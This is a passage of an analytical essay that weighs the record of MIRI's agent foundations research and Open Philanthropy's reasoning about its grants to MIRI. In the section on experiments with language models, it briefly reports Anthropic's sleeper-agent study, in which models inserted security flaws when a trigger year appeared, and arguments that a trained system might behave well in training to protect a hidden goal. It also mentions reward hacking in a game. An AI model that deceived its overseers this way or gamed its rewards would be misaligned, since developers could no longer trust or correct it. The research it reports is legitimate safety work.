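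*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view, that models compress the statistical patterns in their data and don't recover the programs that generate it. For example, after seeing enough digits of pi, Solomonoff's predictor would find the short program that computes pi and predict every later digit. A system that had only learned how often each digit appears would keep giving each digit a 10% chance.

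In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein and colleagues tested how closely ordinary networks can approximate Solomonoff's method. They trained networks on the output of randomly chosen programs, and larger networks predicted it better. So a network can learn some of the method when its training data come from programs, but this doesn't settle what a model trained on human writing has learned.

*From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI as a recipe in which developers add explicit search and planning to an increasingly general predictor. Developers have been doing roughly this, but game programs combined prediction with search long before, so it is hard to credit AIXI with guiding them, though it does describe their approach.

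### The precedent Dewey could not find

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued from this record that agent foundations was unlikely to apply to advanced AI. He described its goal as a complete axiomatic description of reasoning, meaning a set of axioms that fully covers some aspect of reasoning and is chosen because the axioms or their consequences are desirable. His main examples of such descriptions were Solomonoff induction and AIXI. He had found no case in which anyone used one to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided a problem. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

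Dewey also argued that if the theory were going to apply to advanced systems, some early results should already apply to current ones, especially if the two kinds of system are similar. He added that even if a network does approximate Solomonoff induction, knowing this might not tell anyone how the network could fail. The papers on language models have not yet overcome that objection.

The weakness of the argument is that we don't know how many attempts there have been, because nobody has listed them. Dewey allowed that perhaps too few people had tried. If we start by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after *n* attempts without a success, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). That is 25% after only two attempts, Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and below 5% after twenty. These two examples are also not independent, since AIXI contains Solomonoff's predictor.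 The absence of a precedent should therefore lower a funder's estimate, but much less than a long list of failures would.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had defended ideal theories the year before in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He accepted that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for stating claims about what programs do, whereas McCarthy saw logical formalization as the way to build human-level AI. This difference makes the decline of logic-based AI weaker evidence against agent foundations. Soares also argued that if an ideal method wouldn't work, a practical approximation of it probably won't work well either. That is a good reason to look for flaws in an ideal, but it doesn't show that a sound ideal leads to a sound machine, because an approximation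 can lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

### Soares's alternative precedents

Soares answered Dewey in the comments, agreeing that AIXI had had little influence. He explained that it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalties for complexity and searching a tree of moves, so someone who knew those ideas learned little from the combination. He preferred to compare agent foundations with the basic theories of Shannon, Turing, Thomas Bayes and Judea Pearl. Bayes gave his name to the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, and in the 1980s Pearl developed networks that let computers apply it to many connected facts at once. MIRI had already made a similar comparison, writing that neural network researchers could have got quite far without probability theory but would lack the tools to understand modern algorithms.

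Probability is the best of these examples and is close to the precedent that Dewey could not find. It has a short list of axioms, which people can defend by showing that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets certain to lose money. Engineers also use the theory every day to design and correct AI systems. But gamblers and insurers had used probability for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov published the modern axioms in 1933. The axioms formalized a method that already worked, whereas agent foundations researchers want to find the axioms first.

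Pearl's networks reached practical use quickly, which makes them an attractive precedent for a funder with a deadline. But Pearl designed algorithms for computers that already existed, so he could see whether they ran fast enough. In his 2016 comments, Soares said that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms and named Pearl's as an example of what it was not trying to replace. MIRI was "starting with things like Solomonoff induction and working inwards". Pearl's work is therefore evidence that a good theory of reasoning can be useful, but it is not a precedent for MIRI's way of looking for one. Turing's theory came from pure mathematics.

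All four are also remembered successes. A fairer class would include the theories that competed with them. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers had at least five formal methods for uncertain reasoning: probability, non-monotonic logic, fuzzy logic, certainty factors and Dempster–Shafer theory. Only probability became a standard tool of AI research, so by that measure the success rate is 20%. But engineers used fuzzy logic to control trains, certainty factors in medical programs and Dempster–Shafer theory to combine sensor readings. A database uses non-monotonic reasoning when it answers "no" because it finds no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna. If any practical use counts, all five succeeded. This sample is small and omits forgotten methods, but it is a better guide than the four famous successes.

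Soares was right that AIXI is not the only relevant precedent, and that a partial theory can be useful without describing a whole agent. Logical induction is one such theory. But his examples show only that such theories can succeed, which Dewey had not denied.

### What "failed" means

Whether logic-based AI failed also depends on what counts as success. It did not produce general AI, but it left tools that people still use. Planning programs work out sequences of actions for robots, and in 1999 one helped to control NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Constraint solvers find schedules and check chip designs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that automated planning has real practical value and that logic helped people understand planning problems and design algorithms for them.

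The most surprising success is the proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Robin Milner wrote an influential early one in 1972 at McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford. McCarthy's research program was only partly responsible for this success, because Nicolaas de Bruijn had separately begun similar work in the Netherlands, and Lean, the system many mathematicians now use, draws more on his work and that of later logicians. Proof assistants now check mathematics written by AI, including the proofs behind the lattice results of November 2026. Developers also use them to train models, since a checked proof is a reliable sign that the model got the answer right. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way in 2024.

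In 1987, Bobrow and Stefik recommended using logic to show how a line of reasoning leads soundly to a result, not to find the result. Theorem proving is now divided this way, with neural networks finding the proofs and logic confirming them.

| Standard of success | Logic-based AI | Solomonoff induction and AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Produced general AI | No | No |
| Solved a central technical problem | Yes, the frame problem after 28 years | Partly, by including the agent in its world |
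| Engineers use the results | Yes, widely | Rarely |
| Helped to build or correct today's AI models | Yes, through proof assistants | A little, in choosing examples |

The last two standards matter most to a funder of AI safety, and the two theories do very differently on them, partly because the logic tradition produced software. People could run a planner or a proof checker, notice what it did badly and improve it, whether or not they accepted McCarthy's view of intelligence. Nobody can run AIXI, and agent foundations is closer to AIXI in this respect, which suggests that a grant is unlikely to produce such tools unless someone deliberately builds them.

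MIRI made one attempt, adding a limited form of self-trust to a proof assistant called HOL. Soares hoped this would encourage other researchers to build tools for checking AI systems that modify themselves. In 2016 he reported that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed more work first.

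## What does the field's own record since 2013 add?

Agent foundations now has thirteen years of its own results, which a funder might reasonably trust more than the history of quaternions or ciphers. But there isn't much of this evidence, and most of it comes from one institute. Theories built ahead of their use have also often taken longer than thirteen years to reach users. A funder can learn a fair amount from the record about whether these researchers prove results that other theorists want, but much less about whether engineers will ever use those results.

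### What MIRI produced and who used it

MIRI's best-known result is logical induction, the 2016 theory that treats probabilities as market prices. Its clearest later use is in a 2023 theory of decisions by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer. The theory describes an agent that receives reward predictions from many simple strategies, keeps testing the strategies, and follows those whose predictions prove accurate. Demski worked at MIRI, but Conitzer is an established computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

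Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017 to handle puzzles such as the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. An agent following the theory chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of its reasoning, so it cooperates. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published a defense of the theory by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. Critics object that the theory still doesn't define the logical link between the copies' choices.

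Demski and Garrabrant coined the term "embedded agency" in 2018 for the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a simple way to put AIXI inside its world, by letting it predict its own actions along with everything else. Theorists had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. The paper proves some results in favor of the approach and some against it.

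Citations are weaker evidence of use, because they show only that the authors knew of the work. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites MIRI's 2014 agenda, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) cites an essay by Altair. Overall, other theorists have used MIRI's ideas, and several of them worked at MIRI or with its staff. None of these uses meets Dewey's 2017 standard of practical help with an AI system.

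### Did the theory shape experiments on language models?

Defenders of mathematical AI safety research claim a larger influence, saying that many machine learning researchers now study problems that theorists identified years earlier. When skeptics asked for examples, the defenders named Goodhart's law and the fear that an AI system might deceive its developers.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tested the effect on language models. They trained models to earn high ratings from an automated system, an imperfect copy of a second system that stood in for human opinion. With more training, the first system's ratings kept rising, while the second's rose and then fell. The researchers discussed their results using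 Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories.

Experimenters did use the theorists' work, but AI researchers had already seen the effect themselves. In 2016 OpenAI reported that a program playing a boat-racing game had learned to score points by circling and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Theorists gave experimenters better terms for an effect the experimenters would probably have studied anyway.

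Learned optimizers are a better example. In a 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, argued that training could produce a system with a goal of its own, and that the system might behave well during training to protect that goal. In 2024 Hubinger led a study at Anthropic that deliberately built models with a hidden behavior. The models wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Hubinger's team took its question directly from the 2019 paper, when no one had yet seen such a model arise by accident.

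Skeptics reasonably reply that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law was hardly mathematical. The 2019 paper consists of definitions and arguments, not theorems. One defender answered that this reads "mathematical" too narrowly, but was content to call the work foundational conceptual research. The field can then still claim influence, but what a funder should pay for changes, because the ideas that reached experimenters were clear distinctions in plain language, and there is little sign in the record that the theorems helped.

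The defenders did have one example with a theorem. In 2016 Jessica Taylor of MIRI described a quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from, say, the best 10% of a set of ordinary actions instead of always taking the best one. If an ordinary action causes a disaster once in 10,000 times, this quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000. AI developers now often train a model with a penalty for straying too far from its original behavior. This has a similar effect, but they seem to have arrived at it separately.

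Another of their examples fits badly. They describe goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns the wrong goal, as something Goodhart's law predicted. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, a program learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right. The reward had measured the correct thing, so Hubinger's argument about learned goals fits the failure better than an explanation based on a bad measure.

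### Why MIRI closed its team

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for only about four of the thirteen years since 2013. According to a strategy update from MIRI (2024), the institute made it the priority in 2013 and moved most of its effort to engineering-heavy projects in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", referring to the newer projects rather than to agent foundations. MIRI then kept its agent foundations team at the same size.

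In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic that its work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways, though they still praised its research. At the end of the year MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

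When MIRI polled most of its researchers in fall 2023, half expected human-level AI within about nine years. Defenders of agent foundations said it was premature to conclude that time is short, because forecasts are uncertain and governments might slow AI development. They also pointed out that a short deadline lowers the chances of every other approach to AI safety. This is true, but a short deadline hurts agent foundations more than its rivals, since an experimenter can finish a study in months.

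### Was the theory wrong or too slow?

MIRI's stated reason concerns speed, whereas a theory that is wrong because its ideal agents have too little in common with real AI systems would fail however long researchers had. The difference matters even when both diagnoses give the same odds of a useful result today. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the chance of a useful result is the chance that the theory is sound multiplied by the chance that it arrives in time.

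| Diagnosis | Theory is sound | In time, if sound | Useful result | Useful result if the chance of being in time rose to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably wrong | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Probably too slow | 20% | 5% | 1% | 12% |

A funder who thinks the theory was too slow should become much more interested if AI development stalls, governments agree to halt it, or AI models start doing much of the research. A funder who thinks the theory was wrong should ignore these developments and look for researchers with different ideas.

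Most of the evidence suggests that the field has progressed slowly, and some of it points to causes that a new grant could avoid. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski writes that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets and that this slowed the work considerably, though some people at MIRI disagreed. MIRI had kept most of its research private by default, so outsiders may not know about some of its results and failures.

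However, slowness may not be the whole explanation. MIRI now campaigns for a halt to developing the most advanced AI. A halt would give slow research more time, so some readers asked why MIRI wouldn't keep supporting the team in case one happens. A staff member, who was glad the field existed, answered that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. The 2024 strategy update also described the wider field as mostly working on topics that miss the core difficulties. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that people should attempt the problem without first enhancing human intelligence. They may therefore have thought that the problem was too hard for anyone now alive, which would be bad news for successor groups too.

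### What the successors have produced

Vanessa Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which tries to base a theory of agents on the mathematics of learning. CORAL had two researchers and spent about $400,000 in a year, according to *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's unsuccessful request for money to hire a third. It studies how an agent can learn about a world too complicated for the agent to describe in full, which AIXI cannot do. In Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent takes the action with the best guaranteed result.

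Suppose a gambler can play two slot machines. One pays an average of 30 to 60 cents a game, and the other 40 to 45 cents. An opponent can choose any average within those limits before each game. A gambler who knew the limits would play the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 40 cents. A learner has to discover the limits by playing, and its regret is the total amount by which it falls short of 40 cents a game.

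In May 2024 Kosoy announced a method for problems like this one whose regret grows with the square root of the number of games, but did not show that a computer could run it quickly. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast algorithm for a special case with nearly the same regret. Ignoring constants, the regret is about 100 units after 10,000 games and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per game falls from 0.01 units to 0.001. They also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists for them unless P equals NP. They call their work "a small step" toward the learners that AI safety may need.

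CORAL's other recent papers include *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), on a wider class of decisions, and *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), on predictors that can give several answers at once. The Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue for this kind of mathematics, accepted the second paper for 2026. Its reviewers have no particular stake in agent foundations, so acceptance is better evidence of quality than praise from within the field.

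People outside CORAL have also begun to build on its theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first program that learns and acts by infra-Bayesian rules, about six years after the theory appeared. The program had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment with unknown limits like those of the slot machines. This is a modest achievement, since the program was designed to do well in the worst case.

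They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or along with a visible $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box earns $990,000 on average and taking both earns $11,000. The program took only the closed box. Both tests are tiny, but Aryal and colleagues have given other people code to run and criticize, which agent foundations has rarely had.

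Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI, published a theory of concepts called condensation in 2025. As Demski explains in *Condensation*, ordinary compression makes data as short as possible, while condensation arranges it so that people can answer questions by looking up as little as possible. Suppose notes on fluid mechanics and on population growth each need 10 pages of their own, and both need the same 30 pages on differential equations. If each subject's notebook includes the shared pages, someone with a question about both subjects must fetch 80 pages. If the shared pages are in a separate notebook, they fetch 50.

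Eisenstat proved that any two near-ideal ways of organizing the same data contain nearly the same concepts. If this holds for real minds, people could translate an AI system's concepts into their own and check what it means by "harm". But in *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples than the current one, which uses sums of dice rolls. The best-developed version of the theory also has trouble when concepts have similar scales, such as the shape of a tree and the shape of one of its branches. Introductions by other people, including *A summary of condensation* and *Elementary condensation*, explain the theory but do not yet apply it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that only one to ten full-time researchers work on the wider topic.

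Dovetail hopes to turn informal arguments about the dangers of AI into theorems. It studies whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, or whether, for example, a huge table of stored responses could behave the same way. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, from its fellowship program, gives a partial answer by showing that a very simple machine that performs well across many environments must have some structure in its design.

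Another Dovetail fellow started from a theorem by researchers at Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, and gives a way to extract the predictions. For example, a researcher could let an agent choose between two goals, having a door open at most *k* times in ten attempts or having it open more than *k* times. The value of *k* at which the agent switches goals shows how often it expects the door to open. The paper also argues that a well-known theorem from 1970, which people cite for the same conclusion, shows only that a certain kind of agent must behave predictably.

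According to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, Santiago Cifuentes extended the DeepMind result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world, which makes them more like real AI systems. But here agent foundations researchers built on an AI company's work, so a funder should not credit the field with the original theorem.

### How much can one small program show?

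The field's thirteen-year record is a limited test because few people took part. One commenter on the strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter compared them with nineteenth-century physicists who kept looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, because they all took absolute rest for granted.

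Attempts that share assumptions provide less evidence than independent ones. If the outcomes of 15 people's attempts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as two independent attempts (15 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). One institute also decided what most of these people worked on, whether they published, and when they stopped. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, but this covered several programs, so these figures do not give a cost per result for agent foundations.

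The lack of practical use is also weak evidence, because a successful theory might not have been used yet. Of the four earlier precedents with a known lag, only Turing's theory reached users within 13 years. Suppose a funder in 2013 gave agent foundations a 10% chance of eventual practical use, and expected a quarter of successful theories to be in use by now. With no use so far, the chance falls to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.9), or 7.7%. If the funder had expected nine in ten to be in use by now, it would fall to 1.1%. The smaller drop is more reasonable, because the precedents' lags are measured from the publication of a theory, whereas in 2013 MIRI was only starting to look for one.

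A funder also has to decide what would have counted as success, since nobody agreed on a test in advance. The field has produced theorems, including those in the logical induction and CORAL papers, so its own record should now largely replace the reference classes in estimating whether new funding will produce more. It has not produced a tool that makes an AI system safer, and to estimate the chance of that, the funder still has to rely mainly on older programs.

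## How did Open Philanthropy reason about its grants to MIRI?

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million in general support between 2016 and 2020 and published much of its reasoning. It grew out of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its staff compared MIRI's research with cryptography, basic science, earlier theories of AI and the work of graduate students. These comparisons left them doubtful about agent foundations. Their doubts changed little after 2016, but the grants grew.

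### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, was co-executive director of GiveWell. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky decided not to recommend it. The institute wanted to develop a theory for giving a superintelligent machine goals compatible with human interests. Karnofsky (2012) estimated that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked such a theory, switching on a machine that followed it would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster.

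To explain why, Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where researchers often prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in the definition of security. Dai expected proofs about AI to be even more error-prone, and thought researchers would not have decades to improve them. Karnofsky used cryptography to illustrate how a theory of safe AI might go wrong, but the 90% was his own judgment, and neither he nor Dai counted how many security proofs had failed.

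Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks routes and lets the driver choose, whereas an agent would choose a route and drive. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do so too, and he thought this would be much safer. His reference class was enormous, but AI companies have since turned their models into agents. Past software reflected what programmers had wanted so far, which was a poor guide to what they would want from more capable machines.

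Karnofsky's last main objection was that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would probably turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant. He put the chance of this above 90% as well. He did not combine his two estimates, but suppose a theory helps only if its concepts matter and a machine that follows it turns out well. If the chance of the machine turning out well is below 10% even when the concepts matter, the chance that the theory helps is below 1%.

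Karnofsky had doubts about the organization too. It had few impressive endorsements and no clear way to test itself, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, when its budget for the year was $541,080. He warned that people estimating a project's value tend to use organizations they have heard of as a reference class, and those are mostly the effective ones. He would therefore have been wary of funding an apparently weak organization even if he had fully accepted its mission.

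Some supporters replied that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. If that were right, reference classes would hardly matter, because any success rate above zero would be enough. Karnofsky and the institute's most prominent people rejected the argument. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had considered this argument his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters.

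In October 2013 Karnofsky met MIRI's leaders together with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, two researchers who shared some of his doubts. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Steinhardt was not convinced that developers had to build safety in from the start, and Amodei doubted that an AI system would be dangerous just because nobody fully understood the methods it used to recognize objects. Both became advisors to Open Philanthropy and helped review MIRI's research in 2016. They knew the arguments well, but they had been skeptical before they read the papers, so their later skepticism was not entirely new evidence.

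### Hits-based giving

In April 2016 Karnofsky explained in the essay "Hits-based giving" why Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves, as they do in venture capital.

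His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to much larger harvests in poor countries, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. A footnote acknowledges possible survivorship bias and that nobody has counted the failed projects behind each success. Karnofsky replied that the examples did not come from a huge set of possibilities, because each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the same issue. This only partly answers the objection, because a few donors can still have funded a very large number of projects, and a funder needs to count the projects. A later post, *How many hits does hits based giving get*, proposed a study to find out.

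In the essay, Karnofsky advises grantmakers not to insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement, though he considers it a bad sign if no expert agrees. His ideal grant begins with a trusted staff member who knows a field deeply and is very excited about someone whose approach few others appreciate. MIRI's approach was unusual, but the staff who looked most closely at its research were not excited about it. The essay's reasoning therefore allowed a grant to MIRI but gave little reason for a large one.

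### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate and organized a review. It asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. MIRI sent four papers and an unpublished result, logical induction. The technical advisors for the review were Steinhardt, Amodei, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Logical induction, MIRI's best result, received the least scrutiny because it was still confidential and only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

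The advisors and outside reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors also generally doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. In the ten years since, deep learning has produced nearly all the major advances in AI, so this objection is stronger now.

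Open Philanthropy also asked its advisors how much the reviewed work amounted to in total. It summarized their answer as the output of an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

Comparing MIRI to a graduate student uses ordinary academic output as the reference class, and it makes MIRI look expensive. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, or about $2.5 million over 18 months at that rate. If a student costs $100,000 a year, a student could do a comparable amount of research for $100,000 to $300,000. This exaggerates the difference, because MIRI's spending also paid for administration and for research that nobody reviewed. Soares later said that MIRI had released ten papers on its technical agendas in roughly the same period.

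The comparison also measures only how much technical work MIRI did, not how likely such work is to make AI safer. Most students do not choose their topics for that purpose. A student working on a well-known problem can produce more theorems than one still looking for the right problem, but the theorems may matter less.

One advisor gave double Q-learning as an example of good research. It corrects a popular training method that makes AI systems too optimistic about their situations, and the correction improved the performance of real systems. In his published response, Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He thought MIRI could add more by working on questions that did not suit established methods.

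### Did MIRI predict the verdict?

Before the review, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict the results. He gave these chances of each reaction from the outside reviewers.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Actual reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly unimpressed |
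| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

The probabilities he gave for each of the four papers getting a good reaction add up to 0.63, so he expected fewer than one to get a good reaction. One did, and he had given it only a 10% chance. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer found several gaps in its proofs and said that the proofs did not establish the results but could probably be repaired. MIRI then published clarifications.

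MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and called most of the criticism reasonable. Its main defense was that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* showed how to assign probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that rule each other out never add up to more than 100%. *Asymptotic Convergence* showed how to learn from patterns, such as how often a digit appears in pi. Soares considered neither paper compelling alone. But the obvious methods for these two tasks unexpectedly conflicted, and attempts to reconcile them produced the stronger theory of logical induction.

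Yudkowsky had also warned Open Philanthropy that the most useful ideas would look simple. He expected that the core of a technique that worked in a real AI system would take up three paragraphs, and that reviewers would think they could have invented it themselves. MIRI therefore predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

If that is true, the reviews are weak evidence about the research. Suppose a funder starts with a 20% chance that the research is making important progress, and reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it is and 95% of the time if it isn't. After a poor review, the chance falls only to 17% (0.16 / (0.16 + 0.76)). If reviewers would be unimpressed by important progress only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 7%.

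The defense also weakens MIRI's case, because if experts can't recognize progress in a field, a funder has less reason to believe the researchers who say they are making it. Open Philanthropy knew about MIRI's prediction, and the only compelling alternative it saw to the review was long conversations with MIRI and other safety researchers, which it was already having. Later events partly support both sides. Logical induction did impress other theorists, as MIRI had hoped, but nobody has used it to make an AI system safer.

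### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations, and granted $500,000 for one year. It thought someone could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for making a grant at all did not depend on the theorems. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and the advisors and decision makers agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to bring more people, with more varied ideas, into AI safety. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

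Open Philanthropy added that MIRI had already done good in ways that would have been hard to predict, and had a good chance of doing so again. This is a reasonable outside view, but it is based on a few successes of a single organization. Most of them came from publicizing a problem and encouraging other people, so they are stronger evidence about MIRI's influence than about whether its mathematics would be useful.

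Other reasons did depend on the research. Open Philanthropy admitted that it might have misjudged the work, since few people were qualified to assess it. Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Ordinary funders were unlikely to support such work, so if it was better than it looked, Open Philanthropy's money could make a large difference. This argument from neglectedness makes a small chance of success more attractive, but doesn't show that the chance is above zero.

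Open Philanthropy chose the amount using a different comparison with academics. It expected to give about $500,000 a year to strong, though not the strongest, academic groups in AI safety. It did not consider MIRI's research as good as theirs, but said that MIRI's other contributions made up much of the difference. It meant the figure to signal respect without full endorsement. It also warned that in two years it would probably want a clearer case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

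### Dewey's 20% and 10%

In 2017 Dewey published a more detailed account of his doubts, after spending about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda for the review. He wrote about "highly reliable agent design", MIRI and Open Philanthropy's name for the core of agent foundations. His estimates assume that researchers have already developed the theory to a high level of maturity.

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
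|---|---|
| The mature theory would apply to advanced AI systems | About 25% |
| It would significantly help to build safe AI if researchers did little other safety work | About 20% |
| Other safety research is more promising | About 75% |
| It would significantly help, allowing for other safety research | About 10% |

Dewey doubted that the theory would apply, mainly because there was no precedent for using complete axiomatic theories in this way and because such theories were hard to relate to modern AI systems. He lowered his estimate a little further because few AI researchers supported the work, and even some who cared about safety and liked MIRI's other ideas did not. He thought the advisors' opinions were probably the most important evidence on this point.

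Dewey did not always count a lack of supporters against a line of research. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a major step forward for philosophy, though few professional philosophers had taken it up, and he blamed social barriers and poor communication for that. He treated this case differently because a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously had praised it to him, while he had no similar endorsement of highly reliable agent design from AI researchers. This is a defensible way to weigh experts, but it gives a lot of influence to a handful of private conversations.

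Dewey lowered his estimate from 20% to 10% because of a rival approach, in which developers train an AI system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If this worked, he thought agent foundations would have little to add. He gave no formula for combining his estimates. Multiplying 20% by the remaining 25% chance that no other approach is more promising would give 5%, but that assumes agent foundations is useless otherwise. His 10% implies that it would still help in half of the cases where it would have helped without much competition.

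Dewey uses two reference classes in his memo. He found it helpful to see MIRI's work as basic science, meaning research that starts from confusion about something fundamental. This class seemed to him to have an outstanding record, and he cited Michael Faraday, James Clerk Maxwell, Albert Einstein, John Nash and Alan Turing. But when he classed the same work with complete axiomatic theories of AI, he could not find a practical success in that class.

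The two records conflict less than they appear to. Dewey's examples from basic science are famous successes, and he doesn't count the people who were just as confused and discovered nothing useful. His axiomatic theories are a more relevant class but a very small one. A funder could believe that basic science often succeeds but that this way of doing it seldom does. Dewey seems to have reasoned roughly this way, using basic science to explain the work's appeal and axiomatic theories to judge whether it would apply.

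Dewey's estimate would have been lower if he had not trusted MIRI's researchers. He considered them thoughtful, and they had recognized the risks of AI early. He thought it would be wrong to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was as low as 1%. If a funder gives MIRI's view only a 10% chance of being right, and expects a mature theory to help 90% of the time if it is right and 1% of the time if it isn't, the overall chance that the theory helps is about 10% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01). Nearly all of that comes from trusting MIRI. Dewey did not make this calculation himself, but it shows that a 10% credence need not mean that one theory in ten succeeds.

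Soares replied with another precedent. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This small decision still causes security flaws today. Soares feared that the builders of advanced AI could make similar early mistakes that would be hard to correct later. The example shows that such mistakes happen, but programmers have made many other early decisions that caused no lasting trouble. It also doesn't show that a theory of ideal agents would have prevented this one.

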